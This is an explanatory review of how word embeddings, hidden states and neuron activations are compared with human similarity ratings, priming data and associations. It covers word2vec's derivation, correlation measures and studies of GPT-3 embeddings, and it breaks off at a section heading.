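# Word embeddings and internal activations as measures of human meaning in language models

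## What is being compared: word vectors, model activations and human judgments

Word embeddings and internal activations are two sources of numbers that researchers use to compare word meaning in language models with word meaning in people. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People rate "cat" and "dog" as much closer in meaning than "cat" and "car". To find out whether a model follows the same pattern, a researcher needs a set of numbers that represents each word in the model and a way to measure how close two sets are. Much of the disagreement in this field is about which numbers to use. A model computes many different sets for the same word, and some studies take theirs from a different program.

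Most studies have used word embeddings. An embedding represents a word as a vector, or list of numbers, and words with similar meanings should have similar vectors. Other researchers look at activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a text, sometimes down to single units called neurons. In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues at Apple (2025) argued for the second approach and reported that neurons matched human ratings much more closely than embeddings did. Papers in this area call a match between human and model representations "alignment", which is separate from whether an AI system shares human values.

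### Four things called a word embedding

The static word vector is the oldest of the four in common use. Programs such as word2vec, GloVe and fastText learn one fixed vector for each word, based on which words occur together in text. Each vector usually has 50 to 1,000 numbers, according to *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). "Mouse" gets a single vector for both the rodent and the computer device. The finished vectors are stored in a file, and using them doesn't require a language model.

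A language model also has its own table of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word), and its first step with any text is to look these up. Like a static word vector, this input embedding is the same in every sentence, but the model learns it together with the later layers that transform it. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) compared the behavior of eight chat models with the models' internal vectors. They left out the input embeddings, reasoning that these tend to reflect the identity of the word form more than its meaning in context.

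After each layer, the model produces a new vector for the token, called the hidden state, which depends on the surrounding text. Fedzechkina and colleagues use "word embeddings" to mean hidden states, which they took from the final layer of Pythia, a family of openly available language models. Readers who know word2vec could easily think from the paper's title that it evaluates static word vectors, which the team did not test. The main results compare two measures taken from the same models. The best correlation with human ratings was 0.25 for embeddings and 0.79 for neurons.

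The fourth object is the embedding-service vector, the output of a model that a company trains and sells for turning text into vectors, often for search. Sentence embeddings are closely related. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026) used them in *Concept Representations in Vector Space* to compare people's personal definitions of concepts. To make them, developers take a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, and train it further until sentences with similar meanings have vectors that lie close together. Durstewitz and Buehler note that this extra training calibrates the vectors to human similarity judgments, so some agreement with people is there by design. An embedding-service vector is also different from a chat model's hidden state, even when one company sells both models.

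### One word's path through a transformer

Following one word through a model makes the differences easier to see. This example uses the sentence "The vet examined the cat" and a model that reads from left to right, as most chat models do. The steps below follow Jurafsky and Martin's account, with sizes from the original 2017 transformer. Current models are much larger.

1. The model cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with its number in the vocabulary. "Cat" will usually be one token. Rarer words break into several pieces, and a researcher then has to combine the pieces, for instance by averaging their vectors.
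2. The number picks out one row of the embedding matrix, a table with a row for every token. That row, 512 numbers long, is the input embedding. In the simplest design the model adds a second vector that marks the position, here the fifth.
3. An attention layer brings in information from the other words. It computes a "query" from the vector for "cat" and a "key" and a "value" from the vector at each position up to and including "cat". The better a key matches the query, the more weight its value gets. The layer adds up the weighted values and adds the result to the vector for "cat". This is the only step at which information moves from one word to another.
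4. A feedforward layer, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), then works on the vector for "cat" alone. It expands the 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero, and shrinks the result back to 512: $\text{MLP}(x) = \text{ReLU}(xW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2$, where the W's and b's are learned numbers and ReLU is the step that removes negatives. The 2,048 units in the middle are the MLP neurons. The layer adds its output to the running vector too.
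5. The running vector is now the hidden state of "cat" after the first block. It enters a second block with its own attention and MLP layers, then a third. Models stack from 12 to 96 or more of these blocks, and there is a hidden state to read after every one.
6. After the last block the model multiplies the hidden state by an "unembedding" matrix. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a final function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token, perhaps "and" or a full stop.

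A 12-block model thus has 13 vectors for "cat" in this sentence: the input embedding and 12 hidden states. With the MLP width above, it also has 24,576 MLP neuron outputs at the same position. If the earlier words were "She drew a" instead, all of these values except the input embedding could change. Fedzechkina and colleagues searched the attention layers as well as the MLPs for what they call expert neurons, single units whose activation separates sentences containing a concept from sentences without it.

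The content of a hidden state also changes with depth. Jurafsky and Martin explain that it represents the current token in the early blocks but usually represents the next token in the highest blocks, because the model is trained to predict the next token. A final-layer vector taken at "cat" may therefore reflect what tends to follow the word more than what the word means. If a researcher gives a left-to-right model a single word, the model also has no earlier text to determine which sense is meant.

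To measure how a model represents "cat", a researcher has to choose the text to feed in, the layer to read, the units to keep and the measure of similarity, rather than simply look up a vector. Together these choices are called the readout, and two teams can study the same model with different readouts and get different answers.

### From vectors to a score

The most common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors v and w with N numbers each,

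$$\cos(v,w) = \frac{v_1w_1 + v_2w_2 + \dots + v_Nw_N}{\sqrt{v_1^2 + \dots + v_N^2}\;\sqrt{w_1^2 + \dots + w_N^2}}$$

The top line is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds up the results. The bottom line divides this by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Jurafsky and Martin explain that the division is there because, in vectors built from word counts, frequent words have longer vectors, and a raw dot product would make them look similar to everything.

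Suppose that in some collection of text "cat" occurs three times near "fur", four times near "owner" and never near "road", so its vector is (3, 4, 0). Suppose also that the vector for "dog" is (4, 4, 2). The vectors have lengths 5 and 6. Their dot product is 3×4 + 4×4 + 0×2 = 28, and their cosine is 28 divided by 5×6, or about 0.93. If "dog" occurred twice as often near each of the three words, its vector would be (8, 8, 4). The dot product would double, but the cosine would stay the same.

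Now suppose that people have rated the same three pairs from 0 to 10.

| Pair | Dot product | Cosine | Rank by cosine | Human rating | Rank by rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 28 | 0.93 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| dog, car | 20 | 0.67 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| cat, car | 12 | 0.48 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The cosines and the ratings are on different scales, and there is no reason to expect a rating of 9 to correspond to any particular cosine. Spearman correlation gets around this by comparing only the rankings. With n pairs and no ties it is

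$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. In the table every d is zero, so the correlation is a perfect 1. If people had instead put "cat, car" above "dog, car", two of the differences would be 1 and −1, and the correlation would fall to 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Three pairs are of course far too few to tell anyone anything. Fedzechkina and colleagues used 1,000. Some studies prefer Pearson correlation, which works on the numbers themselves and reaches 1 only when they fall on a straight line. For the table above it is 0.96, because the ratings drop much more steeply after the first pair than the cosines do.

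Representational similarity analysis extends the comparison of scores from a preselected list of pairs to every pair in a set of items. It comes from neuroscience, where *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) described it as a way to test models of the brain against measured brain activity. For each of two systems, the researcher makes a table of how similar or different every item is to every other, then correlates the two tables. The method can compare brains, behavior and computer models because the systems only need to share the same items.

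*Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* likens the problem to comparing the layouts of Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo. The cities differ so much in size that overlaying their maps would be useless, but one can list the distances between the city hall, the airport and the main hospital in each city and check whether the two lists are correlated.

Language models present the same difficulty. The eight that Schiekiera and colleagues studied have hidden states of 3,072 to 5,120 numbers, and the 900th number in one model has no counterpart in another. People provide only judgments, not vectors. The team can compare any two systems by turning each into a table of similarities between the same 5,000 nouns. A full table holds 12,497,500 different noun pairs, so the researchers used a sample of 500,000.

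Rotating all of a model's vectors together can change every number in them without changing any cosine. The table would stay the same, so we cannot use it to determine whether a particular unit responds to cats. Questions about single neurons need a different kind of measurement.

### What people supply

Human judgments of meaning come in several forms.

- Pair ratings record how close people think two words are. The set in the Apple study is MEN, from Bruni, Tran and Baroni (2014), in *Multimodal Distributional Semantics*, with 3,000 English word pairs that online workers judged for relatedness. In another set, SimLex-999, "vanish" and "disappear" score 9.8 out of 10, "muscle" and "bone" 3.65, and "hole" and "agreement" 0.3.
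- Triplet choices ask people to pick the odd one out of three items, and *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* draws on 4.7 million such choices over images of 1,854 objects.
- Free association asks people for the words that a cue brings to mind, such as "leash" or "bark" for "dog".
- Priming times measure how much faster people recognize a word such as "dog" when a related word such as "cat" has come just before it.
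- Feature norms collect the properties people list for a thing, for instance that a dog has fur and barks.

Most of these can be converted into a table of similarities. For free association, a researcher counts how often each response follows each cue, treats the row of counts for a cue as its vector, and computes the cosines between rows. Triplets allow a more direct comparison between the model's choices and people's. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* describes the usual procedure for image models, which is to find the two items whose vectors have the largest dot product, count the third as the model's odd one out, and report how often that matches the human choice. With the toy vectors above, the odd one out would be "car". Each kind of data captures different things, so a model that scores high on one may not score high on another.

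### Predicting people and describing a model

Papers often conflate the claim that a set of vectors predicts human judgments with the claim that the vectors show what a given model represents.

For the first claim, it hardly matters where the vectors come from. Durstewitz and Buehler point out that researchers often treat embedding spaces as stand-ins for the way people organize concepts, and cite evidence that embeddings predict how people perform on word association, similarity and analogy tasks. Static vectors serve well for a psychologist who wants a quick estimate of how close two words are for the average reader. But their success is a fact about people and text, and they would work just as well if no chat model existed.

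The second claim needs evidence from the model in question. In over 12 million trials, Schiekiera and colleagues gave a chat model a cue word and 16 candidates and had it choose the two most related to the cue. They used the choices to build a table of similarities for each model, then compared it with the table from that model's own hidden states. The correlation averaged 0.43 across models, layers and ways of presenting the word. Similarities from fastText's static vectors correlated with the hidden states at only 0.20. Vectors of the kind psychologists use as a proxy for human meaning were therefore a rather poor guide to these models' hidden states, and the models' own answers were a better one.

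The closest match to a model's hidden states came, by a wide margin, from the other seven models, whose averaged hidden states correlated with the eighth's at 0.74. The models evidently share much of their geometry. The researchers also tried to predict a model's hidden-state similarities for words left out of the fitting, using fastText, BERT (an older language model) and the other models' hidden states. Adding the model's own choices raised the share of variance explained by only about 0.02 on average, so the choices added little information about what is peculiar to one model. The study covers only common English nouns, and its averages include layers that match well and badly, so the exact figures deserve less weight than their order.

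The distinction also affects how to interpret a poor score. When final-layer hidden states correlate at only 0.25 with human ratings, the model may organize meaning differently from people, or it may organize meaning much as people do and the readout missed it. The correlation alone cannot show which explanation is right. Even a good score does not show that the model uses the information measured, since activations can contain information that the model does not use. Schiekiera and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlational and do not establish that particular features of the hidden states cause the model's answers.

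People who inspect models for safety depend on the second claim. Durstewitz and Buehler mention fairness, harm and truth as concepts on which people and AI systems need to agree for safe deployment. Fedzechkina and colleagues make a similar case for their own work, and object that distances between embeddings do not reveal where in a model a concept is stored. Inspectors are always asking about a particular system. Suppose a developer retrains a chat model on bad data, and the model comes to treat injuries to one group of people as harmless. The fastText vector for "harm" was computed years earlier and would not change. The company's embedding service would also return the same vector as before, unless somebody retrained that model too. Evidence of the change could come only from the retrained chat model's answers or activations.

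Outside inspectors often see only a model's answers, because the company doesn't share the activations. Schiekiera and colleagues suggest using their forced-choice test in such cases, since it gives a partial view of the internal geometry from text output alone. An inspector with full access can also alter the activations that seem to represent a concept. If the model's choices then shift in the predicted direction, that is evidence that the model was using those activations.

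## The case for static word vectors

Many psychologists and social scientists want to know how people understand words, rather than how a particular chat model does. Static word vectors have long been a standard tool for them. They treat the vectors as a map of the meanings that a community of speakers shares, based on reasoning that is older than language models.

In 1954 the linguist Zellig Harris proposed that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. J. R. Firth made the same point in 1957: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." Researchers call this the distributional hypothesis. A reader who doesn't know the word "ocelot" but reads that an ocelot purred, climbed a tree and ate a mouse can guess that it is something like a cat. Lenci (2017) describes distributional semantics, the field that grew out of the hypothesis, as a "usage-based model of meaning". The field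 treats statistics about how people use a word as evidence of what the word means.

*Explaining human performance in psycholinguistic tasks with models of semantic similarity* (Mandera, Keuleers and Brysbaert, 2017) traces the use of word vectors in psychology to two models from the 1990s. Latent Semantic Analysis counts how often each word occurs in each document, and the Hyperspace Analogue to Language counts how often words occur within a few words of each other. Both produce a large table of counts, which researchers then reweight or compress. These "count models" were an odd account of human learning because they need all the text at once, while people learn a bit at a time. Word2vec learns from a small window of text at a time and adjusts its numbers whenever a prediction is off. Mandera and colleagues compare it with the Rescorla–Wagner model, a classic account of how animals and people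 learn to associate a cue with an outcome, though they do not claim that word2vec learns in a fully realistic way.

### How word2vec learns a vector

*Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues at Google, 2013) added a step called negative sampling to an earlier method called skip-gram. The combination is the best-known form of word2vec.

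A window moves through the text. When it centers on "furry" in the phrase "black furry cat", skip-gram takes two training pairs from it, (furry, black) and (furry, cat). Another version of word2vec, CBOW, works in the opposite direction and predicts "furry" from the words around it. Before making any pairs, the program throws away many occurrences of very common words such as "the", which turn up near almost everything. It discards each occurrence of a word with probability

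$$P = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{t}{f}}$$

where f is the word's share of the text and t is typically about 0.00001. A word that makes up a thousandth of the text loses 90% of its occurrences, while words rarer than one in 100,000 lose none.

Word2vec gives every word two vectors, one for when it is in the middle of the window and one for when it is a neighbor. Goldberg and Levy (2014), in *word2vec Explained*, suggest this is because a word like "dog" hardly ever occurs next to itself, so the pair "dog" and "dog" should get a low score. If each word had only one vector, that score would be the dot product of the vector with itself, which can never be negative.

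Ideally the program would work out how probable every possible neighbor is, given the word in the middle. That takes a sum over the whole vocabulary, often 100,000 to 10 million words, for every pair. Negative sampling replaces it with a much easier question: did this pair come from the text, or is it a random combination? The model's probability that the pair is real is

$$\sigma(w \cdot c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot c}}$$

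where w is the vector of the word in the middle and c is the vector of its neighbor. For each real pair, the program also draws k random neighbors and adjusts the vectors slightly to increase

$$\log \sigma(w \cdot c) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \sigma(-w \cdot c_i)$$

This total rises when real pairs get large dot products and random pairs get small ones. Mikolov and colleagues found that 5 to 20 random neighbors work well for small collections of text and that 2 to 5 can be enough for large ones. The program draws words in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 3/4, so a word 16 times as common as another comes up only 8 times as often. Goldberg and Levy point out that without the random pairs, the program could reach a perfect score by giving every word the same long vector.

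After training, researchers usually keep the vectors for the middle position and discard the others. "Furry" and "fluffy" should end up close together even if they never occur in the same sentence, because both must have large dot products with neighbors such as "cat" and "blanket".

### What the vectors encode

In their note, Goldberg and Levy asked why this procedure gives good representations of words and answered, "We don't really know." Later in 2014, they supplied a large part of the explanation in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, where they asked what the dot product of a word and a neighbor would be if training went perfectly.

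Let x be that dot product, #(w,c) the number of times the pair occurs in the text, #(w) and #(c) the totals for the word and for the neighbor, and |D| the number of pairs overall. Over the whole text, the part of the objective that depends on this pair is

$$\#(w,c)\,\log\sigma(x) + k\,\frac{\#(w)\,\#(c)}{|D|}\,\log\sigma(-x)$$

The fraction is the number of times the two words would meet by chance. The best value of x is the one at which the slope is zero:

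$$\#(w,c)\,\sigma(-x) = k\,\frac{\#(w)\,\#(c)}{|D|}\,\sigma(x)$$

Since σ(x) divided by σ(−x) equals $e^x$, this gives

$$w \cdot c = \log\frac{\#(w,c)\,|D|}{\#(w)\,\#(c)} - \log k$$

The first logarithm is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of the two words, a measure that linguists were already using to find words that go together. It compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance. Suppose a text yields a million word pairs, with "cat" as the middle word in 1,000 of them and "purr" as the neighbor in 500. We would expect the two to occur together 0.5 times by chance. If they occur together 50 times, the ratio is 100 and the PMI is about 4.6. With k = 5, the ideal dot product is 4.6 − 1.6 = 3.0.

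The values of PMI minus log k can be arranged in a table with a row for every word and a column for every neighbor. Word2vec in effect splits this table into two much thinner ones, the word vectors and the neighbor vectors, whose product approximates the original. This is called matrix factorization, and it is implicit here because word2vec never constructs the full table.

The result is exact only if the vectors are long enough to reproduce every cell. Levy and Goldberg used Wikipedia text with a vocabulary of 189,533 words, so the table has about 36 billion cells. Vectors of normal length can only approximate it, and the objective makes the approximation closer for frequent pairs. With 1,000 numbers per word, the trained vectors came within about 6 to 7% of the best possible value of the objective. With 100 numbers, they missed it by up to 39%.

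This is reassuring for people who use the vectors as data, because word2vec has no hidden source of knowledge. At least in principle, a researcher can trace the closeness of "cat" and "dog" back to counts of shared neighbors. Compressing the table directly, without a neural network, gave results at least as good on word-similarity tests. The theory still has a gap, because the formula relates a word to its neighbor, while a similarity score compares two words. Levy and Goldberg say they know of no formal proof that the training brings similar words together.

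### How well the vectors predict people

The most direct evidence that static word vectors capture human meaning comes from people's ratings of how related two words are. Baroni, Dinu and Kruszewski, in *Don't count, predict!*, compared 48 settings of the CBOW version of word2vec with 36 count models on the same 2.8 billion words of text. On 1,000 word pairs from MEN, a set of such ratings, the best word2vec vectors had a correlation of 0.80 with people, and the best count vectors had 0.72. The word2vec result is close to the 0.79 that Fedzechkina and colleagues later reported for neurons. Word2vec also chose the right synonym in 91% of 80 questions from an English test for foreign students, compared with 76% for the count models.

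Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014), in *SimLex-999*, concluded that the best models had already reached the level of an average human annotator on MEN, a set of rated word pairs. The human figure, 0.68, is the correlation between the ratings of two of the set's creators. This comparison makes the models look better than they should, because a model's score measures agreement with the combined judgments of a crowd, in which individual quirks tend to cancel out, while the 0.68 measures agreement between two individuals. For WordSim-353, an older set of 353 pairs, Hill and colleagues could calculate both kinds of agreement for human raters. Two raters agreed with each other at 0.61 on average, but one rater agreed with the average of the others at 0.76, slightly better than the best model they cite. The vectors were about as good as a typical rater, which is impressive for a program that had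 only counted and predicted words.

People have to reflect on meaning when they rate words, so Mandera and colleagues also used data from tasks that don't require this. In the Semantic Priming Project, people saw one word, the prime, and then either decided as fast as possible whether a second string of letters was a real word or read a second word aloud. The project covered 1,661 of these second words, called targets, each with two related and two unrelated primes, and the team analyzed 5,734 of the prime-target pairs. They first predicted response times from each word's frequency, length and number of similarly spelled words, then added the distance between the two words' vectors as a predictor.

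| Measure of meaning added | Variance explained, word-or-not decision | Variance explained, reading aloud |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% | 31.2% |
| Latent Semantic Analysis (older vectors) | 43.9% | 32.7% |
| Best skip-gram vectors | 44.6% | 33.2% |
| Best CBOW vectors | 45.5% | 33.2% |
| Best count vectors | 45.7% | 33.2% |

A fairer way to judge a gain of 6 or 7 percentage points is to compare it with the gain from human data. For 2,904 of the pairs, the researchers had free-association norms, which record how often people answer the prime with the target. Adding these norms raised the explained variance in the decision task to 41.7%, compared with 41.0% to 42.3% for the three best sets of vectors. In reading aloud, the norms explained slightly more, at 32.7% against 32.1% for the best of the three. The vectors therefore did about as well as data from thousands of participants, although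 all of these pairs were associates to begin with, which leaves less variation for any measure to explain.

A single distance can only express how related two words are overall. Dolphins and alligators are similar in size and very different in how dangerous they are. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features from word embeddings*, found a way to separate such features. Subtracting the vector for "small" from the vector for "large" gives a direction in the space, and an animal's position along it is

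$$\text{size}(w) = \frac{w \cdot (\text{large} - \text{small})}{\lVert \text{large} - \text{small} \rVert}$$

In practice they averaged the vectors of several such words at each end of the line. They then compared positions on the line with people's ratings for 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals by size or by danger. The positions tracked the ratings for many of these combinations, so the vectors evidently contain more of what people know than the distances between them show.

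Static word vectors also contain attitudes. The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly people sort words into paired categories, and people are typically faster when flowers are paired with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) replaced reaction times with cosines between word vectors. Each flower or insect word's score was its average cosine with a list of pleasant words minus its average cosine with a list of unpleasant words. The average score was 1.50 standard deviations higher for flowers than for insects, with the standard deviation taken over all the flower and insect words. The original study of people found a difference of 1.35, but the two numbers are not strictly comparable because the first is scaled by variation among words and the second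 by variation among people.

The same method reproduced a bias in favor of European American over African American names. It also recovered facts about society. The closer an occupation's vector lay to female rather than male words, the larger the share of women in that occupation in the United States tended to be, with a correlation of 0.90. For a social scientist, such biases are data about the culture that produced the text, but they don't show whether a chat model acts on them.

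### Why researchers chose them

Static vectors fit the data that psychologists already had. Most norms come from people who saw words outside of sentences, so a method that gives each word one vector suits them. Hill and colleagues deliberately collected their ratings this way because they reasoned that choosing a set of senses for each word, and sentences to represent them, would involve many subjective decisions and require many more ratings.

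Static vectors are also quick to train. Mikolov and colleagues trained a skip-gram model on a billion words of news in 14 minutes when they thinned out common words, and in 38 minutes when they didn't. Human norms take much longer to collect and cover far fewer words. A well-known set of feature norms covered only 100 of the priming pairs that Mandera and colleagues studied, while the team's own vectors covered 113,000 words. The team published its vectors for English and Dutch, so anyone who downloads the same file will get the same distances.

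Sivaraman, Perer and colleagues (2021) warn in *TextEssence* that retraining can dramatically change a word's nearest neighbors, even with the same program and the same text. In their study of scientific articles about COVID-19, they trained static vectors for medical concepts ten times on each month's articles and kept only the concepts whose neighbors stayed reasonably stable. They kept 15,100 of 38,451 concepts for March 2020, but only 1,851 of 25,142 for April, which had about a quarter as much text.

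Researchers put up with this because they can choose the training text. Mandera and colleagues found that vectors from 385 million words of film and television subtitles often predicted priming better than vectors from about 2 billion words of web pages, presumably because subtitles are closer to the language people hear every day. The web-page vectors did better on the synonym test, where rare words matter. Somebody studying newspapers from one decade, or one medical specialty, can train on that material alone, provided there is enough of it. Sahlgren and Lenci (2016), in *The Effects of Data Size and Frequency Range on Distributional Semantic Models*, found that neural methods such as word2vec underperform when data are scarce, and that a method based on factorizing counts was the most reliable across different amounts of text.

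Lastly, the geometry of static vectors is convenient. A researcher can compare them by cosine without choosing a layer or correcting for the few oversized coordinates found in some hidden states. Simple arithmetic on the vectors also often gives sensible answers. Mikolov and colleagues reported that "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" is closer to "Paris" than to any other word, and that "Russia" plus "river" is close to "Volga River". The Grand and Caliskan methods depend on this kind of regularity, since both use directions and averages to measure meaning.

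### How they compare with BERT

Some researchers kept using static word vectors after 2018, when BERT and similar models could produce a different vector for a word in every sentence and many expected static vectors to become obsolete. *Where's the Learning in Representation Learning for Compositional Semantics* (Muthupari, Sayeed and colleagues, 2022) studied how well a noun fits a role in an event, for instance that a knife is a better tool than a brick for cutting a cake. Its inputs were separate words rather than full sentences, which ruled out BERT. The paper also cites a large 2022 comparison in which BERT was not necessarily better than well-tuned static vectors for words out of context.

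That comparison covered 44 static models trained on about 3.9 billion words of web pages and Wikipedia. Each word's BERT vector was an average over up to ten sentences containing the word, and there were three versions, taken from the first four layers, the last four layers and the final layer alone. The best static model beat BERT on most of the 25 tests of words in isolation, sometimes by as much as 20 points. BERT had a clear lead only on SimLex-999, with a correlation of 0.55, and its final layer did worst overall. Earlier studies had favored BERT, apparently because their static vectors were much weaker, since BERT's scores were similar to those in this comparison.

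The setup gave static vectors some advantages. Each test compared the best of 44 static models with the best of three versions of BERT. BERT had only ten sentences per word, and no single token for 43% of the words. BERT is also tiny by today's standards, so we can't infer from these results how the hidden states of a current model would do. But the results do show that a vector from a more powerful model is not automatically a better measure of what an isolated word means to people.

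Two other results from the comparison cast doubt on the idea of a single map of human meaning. Word arithmetic was much less regular than the Paris example suggests. On a broad set of analogies, the best static models got 43% right when the relation was grammatical, 16% when it concerned meaning, and 6% for dictionary relations such as the one between "dog" and "animal". And when the researchers compared the similarity tables of 27 models, static and BERT-based, the average correlation was only 0.15. It was 0.44 for the thousand most common words and 0.17 for rare words. The word2vec models agreed much more closely with one another, but different methods applied to the same text can produce different maps, especially for rare words. Benchmarks such as MEN, which has only 751 distinct words, may not reveal these differences.

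### Three objections

The best-known objection is that a static vector mixes a word's senses. "Bank" has one vector for both the financial institution and the riverside. Suppose the two senses had vectors of length 1 at right angles, and the text used the money sense four times as often. An average weighted by frequency would have a cosine of 0.97 with the money sense and only 0.24 with the river sense.

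Defenders reply that a blend of senses is appropriate for a word without context. *BERT's Conceptual Cartography* (2024) likens the static vector, an average over all of a word's uses, to the word's general meaning, as opposed to what a speaker means by it on one occasion. People who rate isolated words also have no sentence to go by. This defense works for "bank" alone but less well for a pair, because, as Hill and colleagues note, the other word often tells people which sense to think of. Someone who reads "bank" and "river" will think of the riverside and give a high rating, but the static vector for "bank" is the same in every pair. Among methods that use a dictionary-like database of word senses, those that best match human ratings compare every sense of one word with every sense of the other and take the closest two, which is impossible with a blended vector. Switching to a language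 model does not solve the problem by itself. *Exploring Category Structure with Contextual Language Models and Lexical Semantic Networks* (2023) points out that averaging a word's vectors over many sentences mixes the senses again, and tests clusters of vectors as an alternative.

Opposites cause a different problem. People write "smart" and "dumb" in much the same contexts, so a program that learns from contexts will tend to place them close together. Hill and colleagues told the raters for SimLex-999 to judge similarity rather than association, and the raters gave this pair 0.6 out of 10. On the whole set, the best model trained on ordinary running text reached a correlation of 0.41 with the ratings, while the average agreement between raters was 0.67.

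Opposites are closely related in meaning, so a measure of relatedness should score them as close. "Small" and "large" may be near each other in the space, but the difference between their vectors still gives a useful direction for projection, and Grand and colleagues used it to build their size scale. Hill and colleagues found that vectors matched the similarity ratings better when they were trained on grammatically linked words instead of all words within a window. Plain cosine is still unsuitable for a researcher who needs to tell synonyms from opposites.

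The third objection is that word2vec learns only from text, without any sensory experience. People know that lemons are sour from tasting them. *The present studies*, an online account of experiments on word recognition, contrasts counts of words in text with human word associations, which indirectly capture more of the sensory and emotional aspects of meaning.

Defenders reply that people write about what they perceive, so text records much of it. The animal sizes are one example, and MEN is another. Its words came from a collection of labeled images, and its creators had set the previous best score, 0.76, by combining text and image features. The word2vec vectors that Baroni and colleagues tested beat that score with text alone. A model without perception can therefore match people's ratings of mostly concrete words, although images might still help, since the text components of the two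 systems also differed. How much text leaves out probably depends on the question, and it is likely to be a weaker guide to the smell of a lemon than to the size of an elephant.

### What the vectors describe

Even the strongest version of this case is about text and the people who write it. The COVID-19 articles show this. In March 2020, the nearest neighbors of the steroid dexamethasone in the vectors of Sivaraman and colleagues included "injury" and "traumatic injury". From May to July, they included prednisone and infliximab, two other drugs that dampen inflammation, as researchers took an interest in dexamethasone for severe COVID-19. The drug itself stayed the same, but the vectors changed because scientists were writing about it differently.

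Only measurements of a language model trained on the same articles can show whether it represents dexamethasone in a similar way.

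## The case for embeddings taken from language models

Researchers who take word vectors from a modern language model hope the vectors will represent human meaning better than word2vec does, because a program that can explain how lemons differ from limes presumably has richer information about both than a table of word counts. They also hope to learn about the model itself, which they cannot do with static word vectors. A set of vectors may achieve only one of these aims.

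### Priming in people and in GPT-3

Fedzechkina and colleagues present their neuron method as an advance on *Overlap in meaning is a stronger predictor of semantic activation in GPT-3* (Digutsch and Kosinski, 2023). Digutsch and Kosinski asked whether words prime each other in GPT-3, a large OpenAI language model, as they do in people. Their human data came from the Semantic Priming Project, which Mandera and colleagues had used to test static vectors. Digutsch and Kosinski used only the task in which people decide whether a string of letters is a word, which covered 6,646 items and 768 students.

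Each target word had three kinds of prime. For the target "lemon", "lime" is a first associate, because "lemon" is the most common answer when people say what "lime" brings to mind. "Sour" is an other-associate, for which "lemon" is a less common answer, and "tourist" is unrelated. The researchers removed errors and extreme response times, put each student's times on a common scale, and averaged them for each pair of prime and target. They took faster responses to indicate stronger "semantic activation". For GPT-3, they sent the words to text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI embedding service that returns a vector of 1,536 numbers for any text, and used the cosine between the two words' vectors as the activation.

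The three kinds of prime fell in the same order for people and for vectors, with first associates at the top and unrelated words at the bottom. But the kind of prime explained 29.22% of the variance in the cosines and only 3.12% of the variance in the students' responses. Digutsch and Kosinski expected such a difference, since a cosine measures closeness directly, while a response time also depends on fatigue and attention. The 29% is also less surprising because the three kinds of prime come from people's own word associations, so the vectors are separating groups of words that people had already separated. Neither percentage measures how well the cosines predict response times for individual word pairs. Digutsch and Kosinski also name no static vectors among their comparison models, so their results give no reason to prefer ada-002 to word2vec as a measure of human meaning.

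The study's second result, which its title refers to, is that the cosines differed a lot among the Semantic Priming Project's 12 types of word pairs. Opposites and "script" pairs (words from the same familiar scene) averaged at the 68th percentile, category pairs at the 63rd and synonyms at the 62nd. Phrasal associates such as "mountain" and "top", which often occur together but mean different things, averaged at about the 30th. The students' responses varied much less by type. Digutsch and Kosinski concluded that GPT-3 organizes words by meaning more than by co-occurrence, and more so than people do.

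The model and people differed widely on some word pairs. "Introvert" and "extrovert" were 3.81 standard deviations above average in the model and 3.06 below average in people. "Mountain" and "top" were about one standard deviation below average in the model and 1.84 above it in people.

This conclusion has some problems. The researchers used the type of pair as a stand-in for co-occurrence instead of counting how often the words occur together. Opposites scored as high as any other type, so the vectors, like word2vec's, are poor at separating synonyms from opposites. Some of the pairs with the highest cosines also look alike, such as "advise" and "advice", which scored four standard deviations above average, so part of the effect could come from spelling. Digutsch and Kosinski warn that the contrast with people may be an artifact of measurement, because students in a priming task may guess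 the next word or look back for a connection between the words, and a cosine involves neither.

### Why they didn't prompt the model

An earlier study had measured priming by giving a language model the prime and recording how probable the target was as a continuation. Digutsch and Kosinski decided against this for GPT-3. People in the original task see words without any context and don't have to complete a phrase, and for a language model even punctuation counts as context. The log probability of "race" was −10.27 after "car", −9.29 after "car" and a comma, and −6.52 after "car" and a hyphen. If these are natural logarithms, the comma made "race" more than twice as likely and the hyphen made it about 40 times as likely. A measure of how close "car" and "race" are in meaning should not depend on punctuation.

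The cosine avoids this problem, but it reflects how GPT-3 generates text less directly than the probabilities do, since their sensitivity to hyphens is part of how the model generates text. A cosine is also the same in both directions, while "mountain" probably brings "top" to mind more readily than "top" brings "mountain". The Semantic Priming Project distinguishes forward from backward phrasal associates for this reason, which a cosine can't do. Some of the low scores for these pairs may therefore be due to the use of cosines.

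### How OpenAI makes an embedding model

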